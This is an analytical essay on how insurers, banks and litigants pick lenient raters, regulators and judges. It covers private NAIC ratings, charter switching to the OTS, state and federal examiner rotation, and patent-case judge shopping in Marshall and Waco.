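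Until 2021 there were six broad designations. The NAIC then switched to twenty, roughly one for each notch. For a bond worth $100 million, the charges changed like this:

| Rating | Capital required before the reform | Capital required after it |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A- | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
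| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

The reform aimed to stop insurers from buying the riskiest bonds in each broad category, but it also increased the reward for a generous rating. An insurer used to gain nothing by getting an A- bond rated AAA, whereas almost every notch is now worth money.

An insurer with an unrated loan can pay the NAIC's own analysts, the Securities Valuation Office (SVO), to assess it, or it can get a rating from an agency. The capital rules have treated a AAA rating the same whichever agency gave it, so the insurer needs only one agency to give the rating it wants.

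Outside investors can check a public rating against the bond's price and other agencies' opinions, and they lose money if they trust a rating that is too high. Far fewer people see a private rating. The issuer wants a high rating because it makes the bond easier to sell, and the insurer wants one because it reduces required capital. The insurer may therefore prefer a rating it knows is generous. Policyholders are the most exposed if the rating is too high, but they never see it.

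Some buyers discount ratings from lenient agencies when they are free to. Financial Times articles reproduced in Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026) report that the investment firms Apollo, Blue Owl and BlackRock refuse Egan-Jones ratings in some of their fund documents. An analyst at another agency described being approached with lists of companies that Egan-Jones or HR Ratings had rated BB and that the analyst's own agency would typically have rated several notches lower. Egan-Jones replied that defaults on private debt had been far lower than its ratings would predict.

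There are also innocent reasons to use a private rating. Borrowers may want to keep their finances confidential, and small agencies claim more expertise in small companies and unusual deals. Small agencies are also faster and cheaper, and some charge less than half as much as the big three for an initial corporate analysis.

### How generous private ratings are

In 2024 the NAIC's analysts made the most direct comparison, using 109 securities that had moved during 2023 from an SVO designation to one based on a private rating. The new designation was higher for 80% of them and lower for 4%. It was 2.74 notches higher on average, with averages of about 3.0 for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 17 cases the change lifted a security from below investment grade to investment grade (BBB- or higher), according to The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle*.

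This sample probably exaggerates the typical gap. An insurer has little reason to replace an SVO designation with a private rating that is no better, so the sample would mostly lack cases where the agency agreed with the SVO. The 2.74 notches are a better measure of what insurers gained from a second opinion than of how lenient private raters are on average. Still, honest disagreement alone would have to be large to produce a gap of that size. If the SVO and the agency made independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, and insurers switched only when the agency's rating was higher, the average gain would be 1.13 times that standard deviation. For the gain to reach 2.74 notches, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.4 notches.

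The NAIC removed the report from its website in May 2025, after it had been circulating for about a year. In its notice, the NAIC (2025) said that the analysis needed clarifying and that people could misinterpret or misuse it, but it did not identify an error. KBRA then accused Fitch of misleading the market by relying on a withdrawn study, and Fitch stood by its conclusions. By June 2026 the NAIC had not published a replacement.

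Gschossmann and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing the agencies with the SVO by looking at bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. After adjusting for features such as maturity, they found that privately rated bonds carried a risk charge 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. When a bond switched from a public rating to a private one, its charge fell. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests that buyers considered them riskier.

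Higher interest is ambiguous evidence, however, because investors also demand it for bonds that are hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tried to separate this effect from credit risk. They studied about 86,000 securities that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, about 10,000 of them privately rated. At purchase, the privately rated securities paid 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated ones with the same rating and similar features. That is roughly the gap between publicly rated A- and BBB- bonds, which are three notches apart.

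To measure default risk directly, Drexler and Polacek counted how many bonds later fell into the lowest NAIC designation. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to do so, a difference equivalent to about one notch and only marginally significant. The gap was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half of the sample (split at BBB+), and there was no gap in the riskier half. They also estimated that if insurers sold all their holdings of a privately rated bond, its yield would rise by about half a percentage point more than that of a comparable publicly rated bond. Some of the extra interest on privately rated bonds therefore compensates insurers for illiquidity, and treating it all as hidden default risk would overstate how inflated private ratings are.

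These estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated securities and 172 among publicly rated ones. The measure may also miss some troubled bonds, because a bond's designation normally depends on its rating, and a private agency may be slow to lower the rating.

Among bonds that paid similar interest, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Insurers had apparently recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it, while the capital rules used the rating without adjusting for that risk. Investors in CDOs before 2008, by contrast, had apparently missed the agencies' upward adjustments.

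### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School compared insurers' actual losses on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC designation. They used annual filings covering more than $4 trillion of assets and measured losses by impairments, the accounting write-downs an insurer makes when it no longer expects to recover a bond's full value. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss, a gap equivalent to two or three rating notches. Loss rates were below 1%, but these were fairly good years for borrowers.

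Privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often despite their higher losses, which suggests that agencies were not updating ratings promptly. Credit Benchmark's *The Transparency Gap in Private Markets* reports that the gap in losses disappeared for bonds that also had a public rating, though Credit Benchmark sells competing credit assessments. This is consistent with the idea that outside scrutiny discourages inflated ratings. But fewer than 4% of the privately rated holdings also had a public rating, and companies willing to get one may differ from the rest.

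KBRA, one of the main providers of private ratings, published a detailed reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who object that an impairment is an accounting judgment, not a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. The data do not identify which agency rated each bond, so they cannot be used to distinguish lenient agencies from strict ones. The reply also argues that the strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, and that the researchers generalized from these bonds to the rest.

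The objection about missing agency names is important because, without the names, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from shopping and how much from catering. The NAIC's split between small and large agencies is suggestive, but it covers only 109 securities. The objection to using impairments as the outcome is weaker now that Drexler and Polacek have found a gap using a different one.

Their results also complicate KBRA's point about investment-grade bonds, because they found the gap among safer bonds but not among riskier ones. The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, and with so few losses, either pattern could be partly chance. There is fairly good evidence that private ratings are too high on average, but it is unclear which are most inflated.

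### Whether the capital rules encouraged it

The 2021 reform raised required capital more for insurers with many A- and BB- bonds than for those with many AAA and BB+ bonds, so the first group had more to gain from higher ratings. If insurers used private ratings only to protect confidential information, both groups should have used them to a similar extent.

Gschossmann and colleagues calculated how much the new charges would have raised capital requirements on each insurer's existing portfolio, then compared insurers before and after the reform. For each one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure, the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds rose by 0.77 percentage points, about half of the average share before the reform. The effect was strongest among insurers with little spare capital. It appeared in publicly sold bonds with private ratings but not in privately sold bonds with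 public ratings, so insurers seem to have been seeking private ratings rather than private lending. The reform led the more exposed insurers to hold portfolios that were safer according to their ratings, but about half of that improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

Drexler and Polacek ran a similar test with insurers' holdings at the end of 2017, because the NAIC had announced the proposed charges that year. Large insurers that stood to lose were already using more private ratings in 2018. The effect peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Small insurers showed no clear response. Drexler and Polacek think stricter NAIC rules may explain the decline. But total holdings kept growing, so private ratings may instead have become routine even for insurers that gained less from them.

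### How much capital is missing

The Columbia researchers estimated how much more capital insurers would need if private ratings matched the bonds' performance. The Royal Gazette reports about $4.5 billion more, while Institutional Investor reports $4.5 billion more each year. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* quotes the study's wording, which is that required charges would rise by "$4.5bn per year". But required capital is an amount that an insurer must have at each reporting date, not an annual payment. The sensible reading is that the requirement would be about $4.5 billion higher in any given year, not that it would grow by that amount annually.

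Cox and colleagues put the figure at about $4 billion, which they get by lowering every private rating by two notches. They call this insignificant because it equals about 0.5% of the industry's $753 billion of capital. They calculate that the industry's capital would fall from 868% of the regulatory benchmark to 830%.

Absolute Strategy Research, a research firm, gives a far larger estimate of $30 billion to $35 billion. This seems to be how much more capital insurers would need to keep their existing safety margins if private ratings came into line with the NAIC's. On KBRA's figures, the benchmark would rise by about $4 billion, so keeping capital at 868% of the benchmark would take about $35 billion more. The two estimates may therefore be much closer than they look.

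The industry as a whole can manage either amount, but some insurers are more exposed than others. Private ratings cover 36% of the portfolio at Everlake, an insurer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, and 24% at Apollo's insurer Athene.

Powell and Morris instead test whether insurers that hold more private credit are financially weaker. In a white paper for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), they conclude that regulators should not treat private credit as a systemic threat in its own right. They recommend basing changes to ratings oversight on observed risk, and warn that overly strict rules could cut off useful investment without making insurers safer. This is a reasonable answer to fears of widespread insurer failure, but it is less informative about the ratings themselves, because private credit and privately rated bonds only partly overlap. Also, any measure of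 an insurer's strength that depends on required capital will look better if the ratings behind it are inflated.

### What the NAIC can do now

The NAIC has gradually made insurers disclose more about their private ratings, at least to the NAIC itself. Insurers have had to submit proof of these ratings since the 2019 year-end filings, and the rating agency's written reasoning since 2022. Since 2024, a bond filed without that reasoning gets a designation equivalent to CCC and a capital charge of 23.8%.

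A bigger change took effect on 1 January 2026, when state regulators and NAIC staff gained the power to contest a rating they think is not a reasonable assessment of risk. One agency's rating is therefore no longer always enough. They may compare the bond with similar ones rated by other agencies, check whether it pays unusually high interest for its rating, and consider the SVO's own analysis. Drexler and Polacek's results support using interest rates as a warning sign, although the test will also catch some accurately rated bonds that pay more only because they are hard to sell. The power's effect will depend on how often regulators use it, since they must pick out doubtful ratings one at a time.

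The NAIC also plans to vet the agencies themselves and may stop accepting ratings in its capital rules from agencies with persistent problems. Its draft framework, published in May 2026, combines statistical tests with a review of each agency's practices. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), the responsible working group discussed public comments on 12 August and asked its staff and the accounting firm PwC for a revised version. The NAIC says any sanctions would affect only its own reliance on an agency's ratings, and that it has not decided when a provisional acceptance period for agencies would begin. In June, hackers breached the system that assigns designations. By late August, the NAIC had not restored all its systems and had extended its deadlines for private ratings, as Recamara (2026) reported in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters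 breach*.

When the NAIC defended state regulation to Senator Elizabeth Warren in September 2026, it cited its power to challenge ratings. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports a warning from Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, that states may be tempted to attract insurers by loosening solvency rules. Vetting the rating agencies would not prevent that, because insurers would be choosing a lenient regulator rather than a lenient rater.

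## Banks that choose their regulator

American banks can also choose who regulates them. Since 1863 they have been able to get a charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. Federal deposit insurance covers banks with either kind of charter, so ordinary depositors have little reason to avoid a bank whose regulator is lenient.

### How a charter determines the supervisor

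A bank that takes a state charter also decides whether to join the Federal Reserve System (the Fed), the US central bank. If it doesn't join, its federal supervisor is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Thrifts, or savings and loans, specialise in home loans and had their own federal regulator until 2011. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) explains who supervises commercial banks and who charges them for it. The table adds thrifts.

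| Charter | Supervisor | Who charges the bank |
|---|---|---|
| National | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | OCC |
| State, member of the Fed | State banking department and the Fed | Most state departments |
| State, not a member | State banking department and the FDIC | Most state departments |
| Federal thrift, until 2011 | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | OTS |

The OCC gets almost its whole budget from these fees, and UPI (2008) reported that the OTS also relied on fees from the firms it regulated. This is a form of applicant-pays, and one large bank can provide a large share of an agency's revenue. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase moved to a national charter in 2004. A sound bank can leave without its current regulator's permission, but the new regulator has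 to accept it.

Between 1977 and 2003, 10.8% of banks changed their main federal regulator at least once, many for innocent reasons. About a third of the 2,298 changes followed mergers, which often brought together banks with different regulators. Managers usually said they wanted to offer new products, cut compliance costs or expand nationwide more easily. Chase Manhattan, for example, changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance.

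A new charter can also shield a bank from an investigation. *Neglect and Inaction* (2009), a brief from the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, describes how West Virginia's attorney general spent years investigating Capital One's credit card practices. In 2008 the company converted to a national bank, and a federal judge concluded that under the OCC's rules the investigation had to stop, even into conduct before the conversion.

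### Countrywide moves to the OTS

Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender, had owned a national bank since 2001. The OCC supervised the bank and the Fed supervised the parent company. In November 2006 Countrywide announced that it would exchange the national charter for a thrift charter, which would replace both regulators with the OTS.

Countrywide said it wanted a single regulator that focused on housing. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that outsiders suspected other motives. Six weeks earlier, the federal agencies had issued joint guidelines on riskier kinds of mortgage, and many in the industry expected the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to apply them least strictly. The OTS was also in a stronger legal position to override state lending laws.

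*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's explanation that the OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals and that the Fed had criticised option ARMs. These are adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

Countrywide planned to move $88.9 billion of its $195 billion in assets to the new charter. In return, according to *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), the OTS promised more flexible oversight of Countrywide's mortgage lending. Scott Polakoff, the agency's deputy director, said it had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment. The OTS gained a large source of fees in a year when Citigroup had decided to take $174 billion of assets elsewhere and Capital One was also leaving. The OTS approved the charter in March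 2007 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete*, 2007).

Countrywide soon had to sell itself to Bank of America to avoid failing. By the end of November 2008, the government had seized three of the largest firms under the OTS: IndyMac, Downey and Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual's collapse was the largest bank failure in American history.

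The move to the OTS probably came too late to cause Countrywide's collapse. The company had built up its risky lending under the OCC and continued it under the OTS. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Countrywide's failure was already certain when it became a thrift. Cato also called the thrift a very small part of Countrywide's balance sheet, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to move 46% of its assets. But Cato's point about timing is sound, since the mortgage boom was nearly over by March 2007. The case is better evidence that a bank sought a softer regulator than that the softer regulator caused its collapse.

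The OTS had supervised Washington Mutual for years, so that bank shows more of what the agency's supervision was like. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OTS never used its formal enforcement power against the bank. The inspector general also found that the OTS had directed IndyMac and another thrift, BankUnited, to backdate capital injections, which kept them classed as well capitalised. ProPublica's *Banks' Favorite Toothless Regulator* notes that the agency called the firms it oversaw "customers". This is consistent with catering, but an agency can also be weak because it is short of staff or believes in light regulation.

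### Taking turns to examine the same bank

To find out which agency is more lenient, Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that had no say in who examined them next. Average ratings across all banks cannot show this, because safer banks may prefer one agency.

Bank examiners summarise their findings in a CAMELS rating, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and prevent it from merging or opening branches. The Riegle Act of 1994 allowed a state examination to replace a federal one at healthy state-chartered banks. State and federal examiners then alternated every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks.

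Federal and state examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition, so over many banks and years both should have found banks in about the same health. Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank only with itself to remove lasting differences between banks, and adjusted for the quarter to remove changes in the national economy. Any systematic gap that remains should come from the examiner, including any changes the bank made in response to that examiner.

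Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners gave worse ratings than state examiners. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings that a single bank received over time. Changes in rating show the same pattern:

| Banks | Share of downgrades by federal examiners | Share of upgrades by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Fed | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members, which the FDIC examined | 60% | 46% |
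| All | 62% | 45% |

Assuming federal and state examiners each did half the examinations, federal examiners were about 1.6 times as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. For downgrades to 3 or worse, which signal real concern, the ratio was about 2.2. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. On average, a bank's rating worsened at federal examinations and partly recovered at the next state examination.

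Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some began to adjust their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. If they did this to get a better rating, the study understates how much the examiners differed.

### Whether the tougher examiners were right

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, objected to a draft of the study (CSBS 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners shared findings and often worked together, so the researchers could not attribute a rating to one side. But cooperation should bring the two sides' ratings closer together, so it doesn't explain the gap well. Agarwal and colleagues also found the same result after excluding the larger non-member banks, which state and FDIC examiners inspected jointly.

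CSBS also pointed out that in the draft, the FDIC was more likely than the states to both upgrade and downgrade non-member banks, which made up 86% of the observations. The FDIC might therefore simply have changed ratings more often. The 2013 version doesn't support this objection, because state examiners made 54% of the upgrades at those banks.

A more serious objection is that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, since state examiners may understand local conditions that federal examiners miss. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened to the banks. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. Within the sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past gap raised its chance of later becoming a problem bank (one rated 4 or 5) by 40%. This suggests that federal examiners had seen real trouble earlier than state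 examiners.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because no rotation schedule determined which states or banks would have lenient examiners. The researchers accept that interpreting it causally requires further assumptions. In their 2013 abstract, they wrote that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the 2014 journal version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they wrote only that it may do so.

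The strongest predictor of state leniency was local unemployment, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to be strict with banks when the local economy was weak. Shortages of money and trained staff also mattered. Competition for fees is another plausible cause, since most states charge banks for supervision and the Fed and FDIC do not. The researchers found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. An approver can be lenient for reasons unrelated to winning applicants, and applicants can still take advantage of it. States with more lenient examiners gained more new banks, though this is only a correlation.

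The rota prevented shopping by assigning the examiner, but it also made supervision more lenient overall because it dropped the second examination. Before it began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period, so the bank had to satisfy the tougher of the two each time. Afterwards it faced the tougher one half as often. Compared with similar national banks and thrifts, banks that joined the rota got better ratings and held slightly less capital.

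### What banks gain by switching

Rezende asked whether banks get better ratings after moving between national and state charters. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks with the same rating, about a third of those that kept their charter got an upgrade, compared with about half of those that switched.

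These differences might have innocent explanations. Regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so those that manage to switch may be the healthier ones. Banks may also move to whichever regulator already thinks better of them. To rule these out, Rezende looked at moves that banks made to save on fees:

1. Actual fees depend partly on ratings, so Rezende calculated what each bank would pay each regulator if only its size counted.
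2. Fee schedules have kinks and jumps. New York's fees, for instance, rise sharply once a bank has $50 million in assets. Banks of nearly the same size can therefore have quite different reasons to switch.
3. If banks that switch because of fees also get better ratings, their health and their expectations about ratings are unlikely to be the reason.

By this method, switching raised a bank's chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%. The effect was large in both directions, which suggests that regulators were generous to newcomers, and that would be catering. Softer standards at the states than at the OCC could not alone explain it. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched were also more likely to fail, which is consistent with inflated ratings. The near-100% figure should be treated with some caution, because the method is most informative about banks whose decision depended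 on fees, and these may not be typical.

Colonial Bank shows how switching regulators can pre-empt a bad rating. It moved from one federal regulator to another in 1997, took a national charter in 2003, which put it under the OCC, and returned to a state charter in 2008, a year before it failed. The OCC had rated the bank 2 in 2007 but was pursuing a downgrade when Colonial left, and believed its recent findings had prompted the move.

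Rosen reached a more favourable view of switching. He followed banks for five years before and after a change of federal regulator, leaving out recent mergers, and compared them with similar banks that never changed. By the fifth year after the change, the switching banks' annual profits had risen by 0.09% of assets, about a tenth of their earlier average. Their capital cushions shrank by about 5%, but their risk of failure did not rise. Profits rose only after switches made from 1992 onwards.

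Rosen took this as evidence of beneficial competition. An examiner who wants a quiet life may obstruct sensible changes, since regulators get the blame when a bank fails but little credit when a new product works. The freedom to switch regulators protects banks from such examiners and lets regulators specialise.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Rosen asked whether banks became riskier after switching, while Rezende asked whether they were riskier than their ratings implied. A bank could be no riskier than before and still have too good a rating. Rosen's data also end in 2003, before the crisis that tested many of these banks.

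Zaring and Donelson compared the share returns of thrifts and banks during the crisis. Zaring reported in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision*, in The Regulatory Review, that thrift shares did only marginally worse than bank shares in 2008, if at all. Firms that had recently switched to or from a thrift charter showed no significant difference in returns. The samples of switchers were small, and Zaring did not present the results as definitive. Share prices also measure supervision only indirectly, because investors may already have allowed for a lax regulator, and the deposit insurer bears some of the losses when a bank fails.

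### When thrifts got a stricter supervisor

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, and on 21 July 2011 its 708 remaining thrifts moved to new supervisors, 649 to the OCC and 59 to the FDIC. The thrifts did not choose the change, which applied to strong and weak ones alike. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) used the transfer to study the effects of stricter supervision, comparing the thrifts with commercial banks that kept their regulators.

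Thrifts formerly supervised by the OTS soon reported more bad loans. The share of loans they classed as non-performing rose by 0.38 percentage points relative to commercial banks. Their provisions for future losses and their write-offs also rose. Each increase was 20% to 30% of the measure's average. One thrift company disclosed that it had moved $67 million of loans into worse categories to match its new regulator's standards.

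The timing makes it unlikely that the loans themselves had suddenly deteriorated. Before the transfer, thrifts reported fewer bad loans than commercial banks with similar business. The gap reversed sharply when the new supervisors arrived, and the adjustment was largely complete by early 2013. This is the best evidence that the OTS was lenient, although it comes from the agency's last years, not the boom.

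Thrifts' lending to small businesses rose by about 10% under stricter supervision, relative to other banks in the same county and year, even though admitting losses uses up capital and might have forced them to lend less. Thrifts with plenty of capital accounted for the increase, while those with less capital than average cut back.

Granja and Leuz argue that the new supervisors pushed thrifts to manage themselves better. Formal agreements with the thrifts more often demanded better risk ratings, stress tests and checks on borrowers. More directors and executives also left. Small-business lending grew most at thrifts that replaced executive directors, had high board turnover or adopted formal risk models. Returns on assets did not improve, so the changes cost about as much as they earned, which may be why thrifts had not made them earlier.

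The lending data cover only institutions with more than $1 billion in assets and do not show who the borrowers were or what interest they paid. The extra loans could therefore have been riskier, but Granja and Leuz found no sign of this in the thrifts' later delinquencies. At least for institutions with enough capital, a stricter regulator did not mean less credit for small businesses.

### Failures where nobody could choose

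Cato also objects more broadly that some of the worst failures happened at firms that could not choose their regulator. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Congress had created, had no choice. Cato says the same of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and of Northern Rock in Britain. Among developed countries, only the United States, Germany and Liechtenstein had more than one bank supervisor, but the crisis spread far beyond those three.

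This is a strong argument against treating regulator shopping as the main cause of the crisis. But shopping could still have done harm where it was possible, and the evidence from the rota and from the end of the OTS does not depend on what caused the crisis.

Federal regulators could also be lenient with banks that were too important to let fail. CSBS cites minutes from November 2008, when the FDIC was considering emergency help for Citigroup. The OCC had given the company's liquidity a middling 3, even though the agency was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks for lack of cash. The head of the OCC explained that the rating took the expected rescue into account. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, replied that her agency did not rate other banks that way.

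State-chartered institutions did not do worst in the crisis either. According to the Center for Responsible Lending, the share of home loans in arrears in September 2008 was twice as high at national banks as at state banks, and more than four times as high at federal thrifts as at state thrifts. These figures are not adjusted for loan type or borrower location. They are compatible with the rota study, in which the tougher examiners came from the Fed and the FDIC, because national banks and federal thrifts were supervised by the OCC and the OTS. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear difference between state examiners and either of those two agencies, and drew no conclusion about them because banks had chosen to be supervised by them.

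### Limits on switching

In 2009 federal and state regulators issued a joint statement on banks that change charters to escape supervision. According to Rezende's summary, a regulator should reject a bank that is under serious enforcement action. It should consult the FDIC, and where relevant the Fed, before accepting a bank whose current supervisor has rated it 3 or worse, or plans to. The bank should also keep its existing rating after the move. If regulators follow the statement, they cannot attract a bank by offering an immediate upgrade.

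Section 612 of Dodd-Frank generally bars a bank from converting its charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding over a significant supervisory matter, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*. The bank can still convert if the new regulator has a plan to deal with the problem and the current one does not object.

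The legal bar applies only after the current regulator has acted. Colonial left while the OCC was still pursuing its downgrade, so a bar on banks under enforcement might not have applied to it. The 2009 statement would have, at least in principle, because it covers planned downgrades. But the statement relies on the new regulator to consult others and take their warnings seriously, even if that regulator stands to gain the bank's fees.

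Cato proposed letting banks choose their regulator but charging more for deposit insurance under charters with a record of heavy losses. A bank would then pay more for choosing a lax regulator. But careful banks under those charters would also pay more, and premiums based on past losses would rise only after the losses had occurred.

Closing the OTS removed one lenient option but left banks with a choice between the OCC and a state regulator, and between the Fed and the FDIC. Of the 649 former thrifts that went to the OCC, only 88 had moved to another regulator about four years later. Granja and Leuz take this as a sign that banks saw little difference between the remaining agencies. Banks still consider switching, and *Is the Grass Greener?*, Bank Director's guide for bank executives, advises them to consider how far state regulators defer to the Fed and FDIC, and whether their bank relies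 on a national charter to override state laws.

In July 2025 Congress gave a similar choice to issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value in dollars. Under the GENIUS Act, issuers with no more than $10 billion outstanding can opt for state regulation if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. That requirement may not prevent differences in supervision, since state and federal examiners reached different results when they rated the same banks on the same CAMELS scale.

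## Choosing the judge: civil lawsuits and search warrants

Federal judges in the United States earn no fees from the cases they attract, unlike rating agencies and many bank regulators. They hold office for life on fixed salaries, and every judge of a court has the same authority. Plaintiffs have still often been able to choose which judge hears their case, and a few judges have made an effort to be chosen. Police officers seeking search warrants may have less choice of judge, but they can sometimes choose when to apply.

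### Filing where one judge sits

The United States has 94 federal district courts, many with divisions in several towns. A plaintiff who can sue in a district can often file in any of its divisions, and each court issues orders assigning judges to the cases from each division. If a single judge takes all of a division's civil cases, filing there amounts to choosing that judge. If two judges share the work, the plaintiff has about an even chance of getting the one they want.

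Choosing a single judge is much more precise than choosing a favourable part of the country. Suppose a district has 12 judges, 3 of whom would rule for the plaintiff. With random assignment, the plaintiff has a 25% chance of success, but filing in a division where one of those three sits alone makes success certain. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, compares choosing a pool of judges to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random panel, and choosing one judge to a prosecutor putting jurors on the panel.

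### Patent cases in Marshall and Waco

Patent owners have used this freedom heavily. For years they favoured the Eastern District of Texas, especially the small town of Marshall. According to *EDTX's Resurgence as the Top Patent Hot Spot*, a post by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the district was one of the first to adopt special rules for patent cases, and in 2015 it received more than 36% of the country's patent suits.

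Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that the district's judges brought this about. The plaintiff alone chooses the court, so a judge who wants more cases has to please only plaintiffs. Even a few such judges matter, because they will attract a disproportionate share of cases. Klerman and Reilly found that judges in the Eastern District had distorted their practices on case management, transfers to other courts, the exchange of evidence, suits against several defendants, and summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial.

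Such practices help plaintiffs even if every trial is fair. Suppose a defendant facing a worthless claim would spend $1 million to win at summary judgment and $3 million to win at trial. Because each side in an American patent case normally pays its own lawyers, a defendant in a court that rarely grants summary judgment would save money by settling for anything below $3 million. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* likewise attributes the concentration of patent cases in Marshall and Waco to the settlement leverage that judges there give patent owners.

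Forum selling is a form of catering, but judges don't receive the fees that encouraged it among rating agencies. In *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?*, Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) point out that judges have also competed for bankruptcy and antitrust cases, and ask why someone with a fixed salary would seek more work, some of it very complex. Klerman and Reilly suggest that judges may be motivated by prestige, benefits to the local area, or re-election, though federal judges don't face voters.

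In 2017, the Supreme Court broke up the concentration of patent cases in Marshall. It ruled in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that a patent owner could sue an American company only in the state where it was incorporated, or in a district where it had an established place of business and had allegedly infringed the patent. Many cases moved to Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated.

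The ruling limited which districts a plaintiff could use, but not which judge within a district. The Western District of Texas includes both Austin, where many technology companies have offices, and Waco, about 100 miles away. Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became Waco's only federal district judge in 2018. He began encouraging patent lawyers across the country to file there, according to a Volokh Conspiracy post by the law professor Stephen Vladeck. Patent Progress (2020), a blog run by a technology trade group, estimated that the Western District would receive one in five of that year's patent suits, nearly all of which would go to Albright. It also reported that more than 85% of the district's patent suits came from non-practising entities, which own patents but don't make products from them.

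Waco had hardly any patent cases before Albright arrived, which is good evidence that plaintiffs were choosing the judge rather than the place. They may have chosen him for his expertise rather than his leniency, so transfer rulings are better evidence of leniency. The law firm Troutman (2022) reported that Albright and Rodney Gilstrap, the judge in Marshall, rarely let defendants move patent cases elsewhere, despite numerous appeals court orders requiring transfers. The appeals court grants such an order only when a judge has clearly erred, so repeated orders suggest that at least some of the refusals favoured plaintiffs more than the law allowed.

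By then the Western District had 22% of patent filings and the Eastern District had 10%. Two senators had written to Chief Justice John Roberts about Waco, and Roberts raised concerns about judge shopping in patent cases in 2021, as Sterne Kessler's *Judge Shopping Policy Revisal May Make Issue Worse* recounts. In July 2022 the Western District's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco go at random to one of 12 judges, including Albright. A plaintiff's chance of getting him fell from near certainty to about 8%.

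Filings in Waco dropped, but by 2025 the Eastern District was again the country's busiest patent court. The 2022 order did not apply there, and *TC Heartland* still let plaintiffs use the district to sue foreign companies and companies with premises there. Each remedy reduced the concentration it targeted, but patent owners could still look for a favourable judge elsewhere.

### Lawsuits against government policy

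Plaintiffs challenging government policies have more to gain from a favourable judge, because a single ruling could stop a policy nationwide. Until 2025 this came close to a rule that one yes is enough, since the government had to defend its policy successfully in every court while its opponents needed only one judge to block it. Each extra lawsuit in a different court therefore improved the opponents' chances, and those who could choose a sympathetic judge might need only one lawsuit.

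In a 2024 post, Gugliuzza and Anderson describe Republican state attorneys general and conservative activists filing such challenges mainly in Amarillo and Wichita Falls, both in the Northern District of Texas. Their targets included federal policies on abortion, immigration and gun control.

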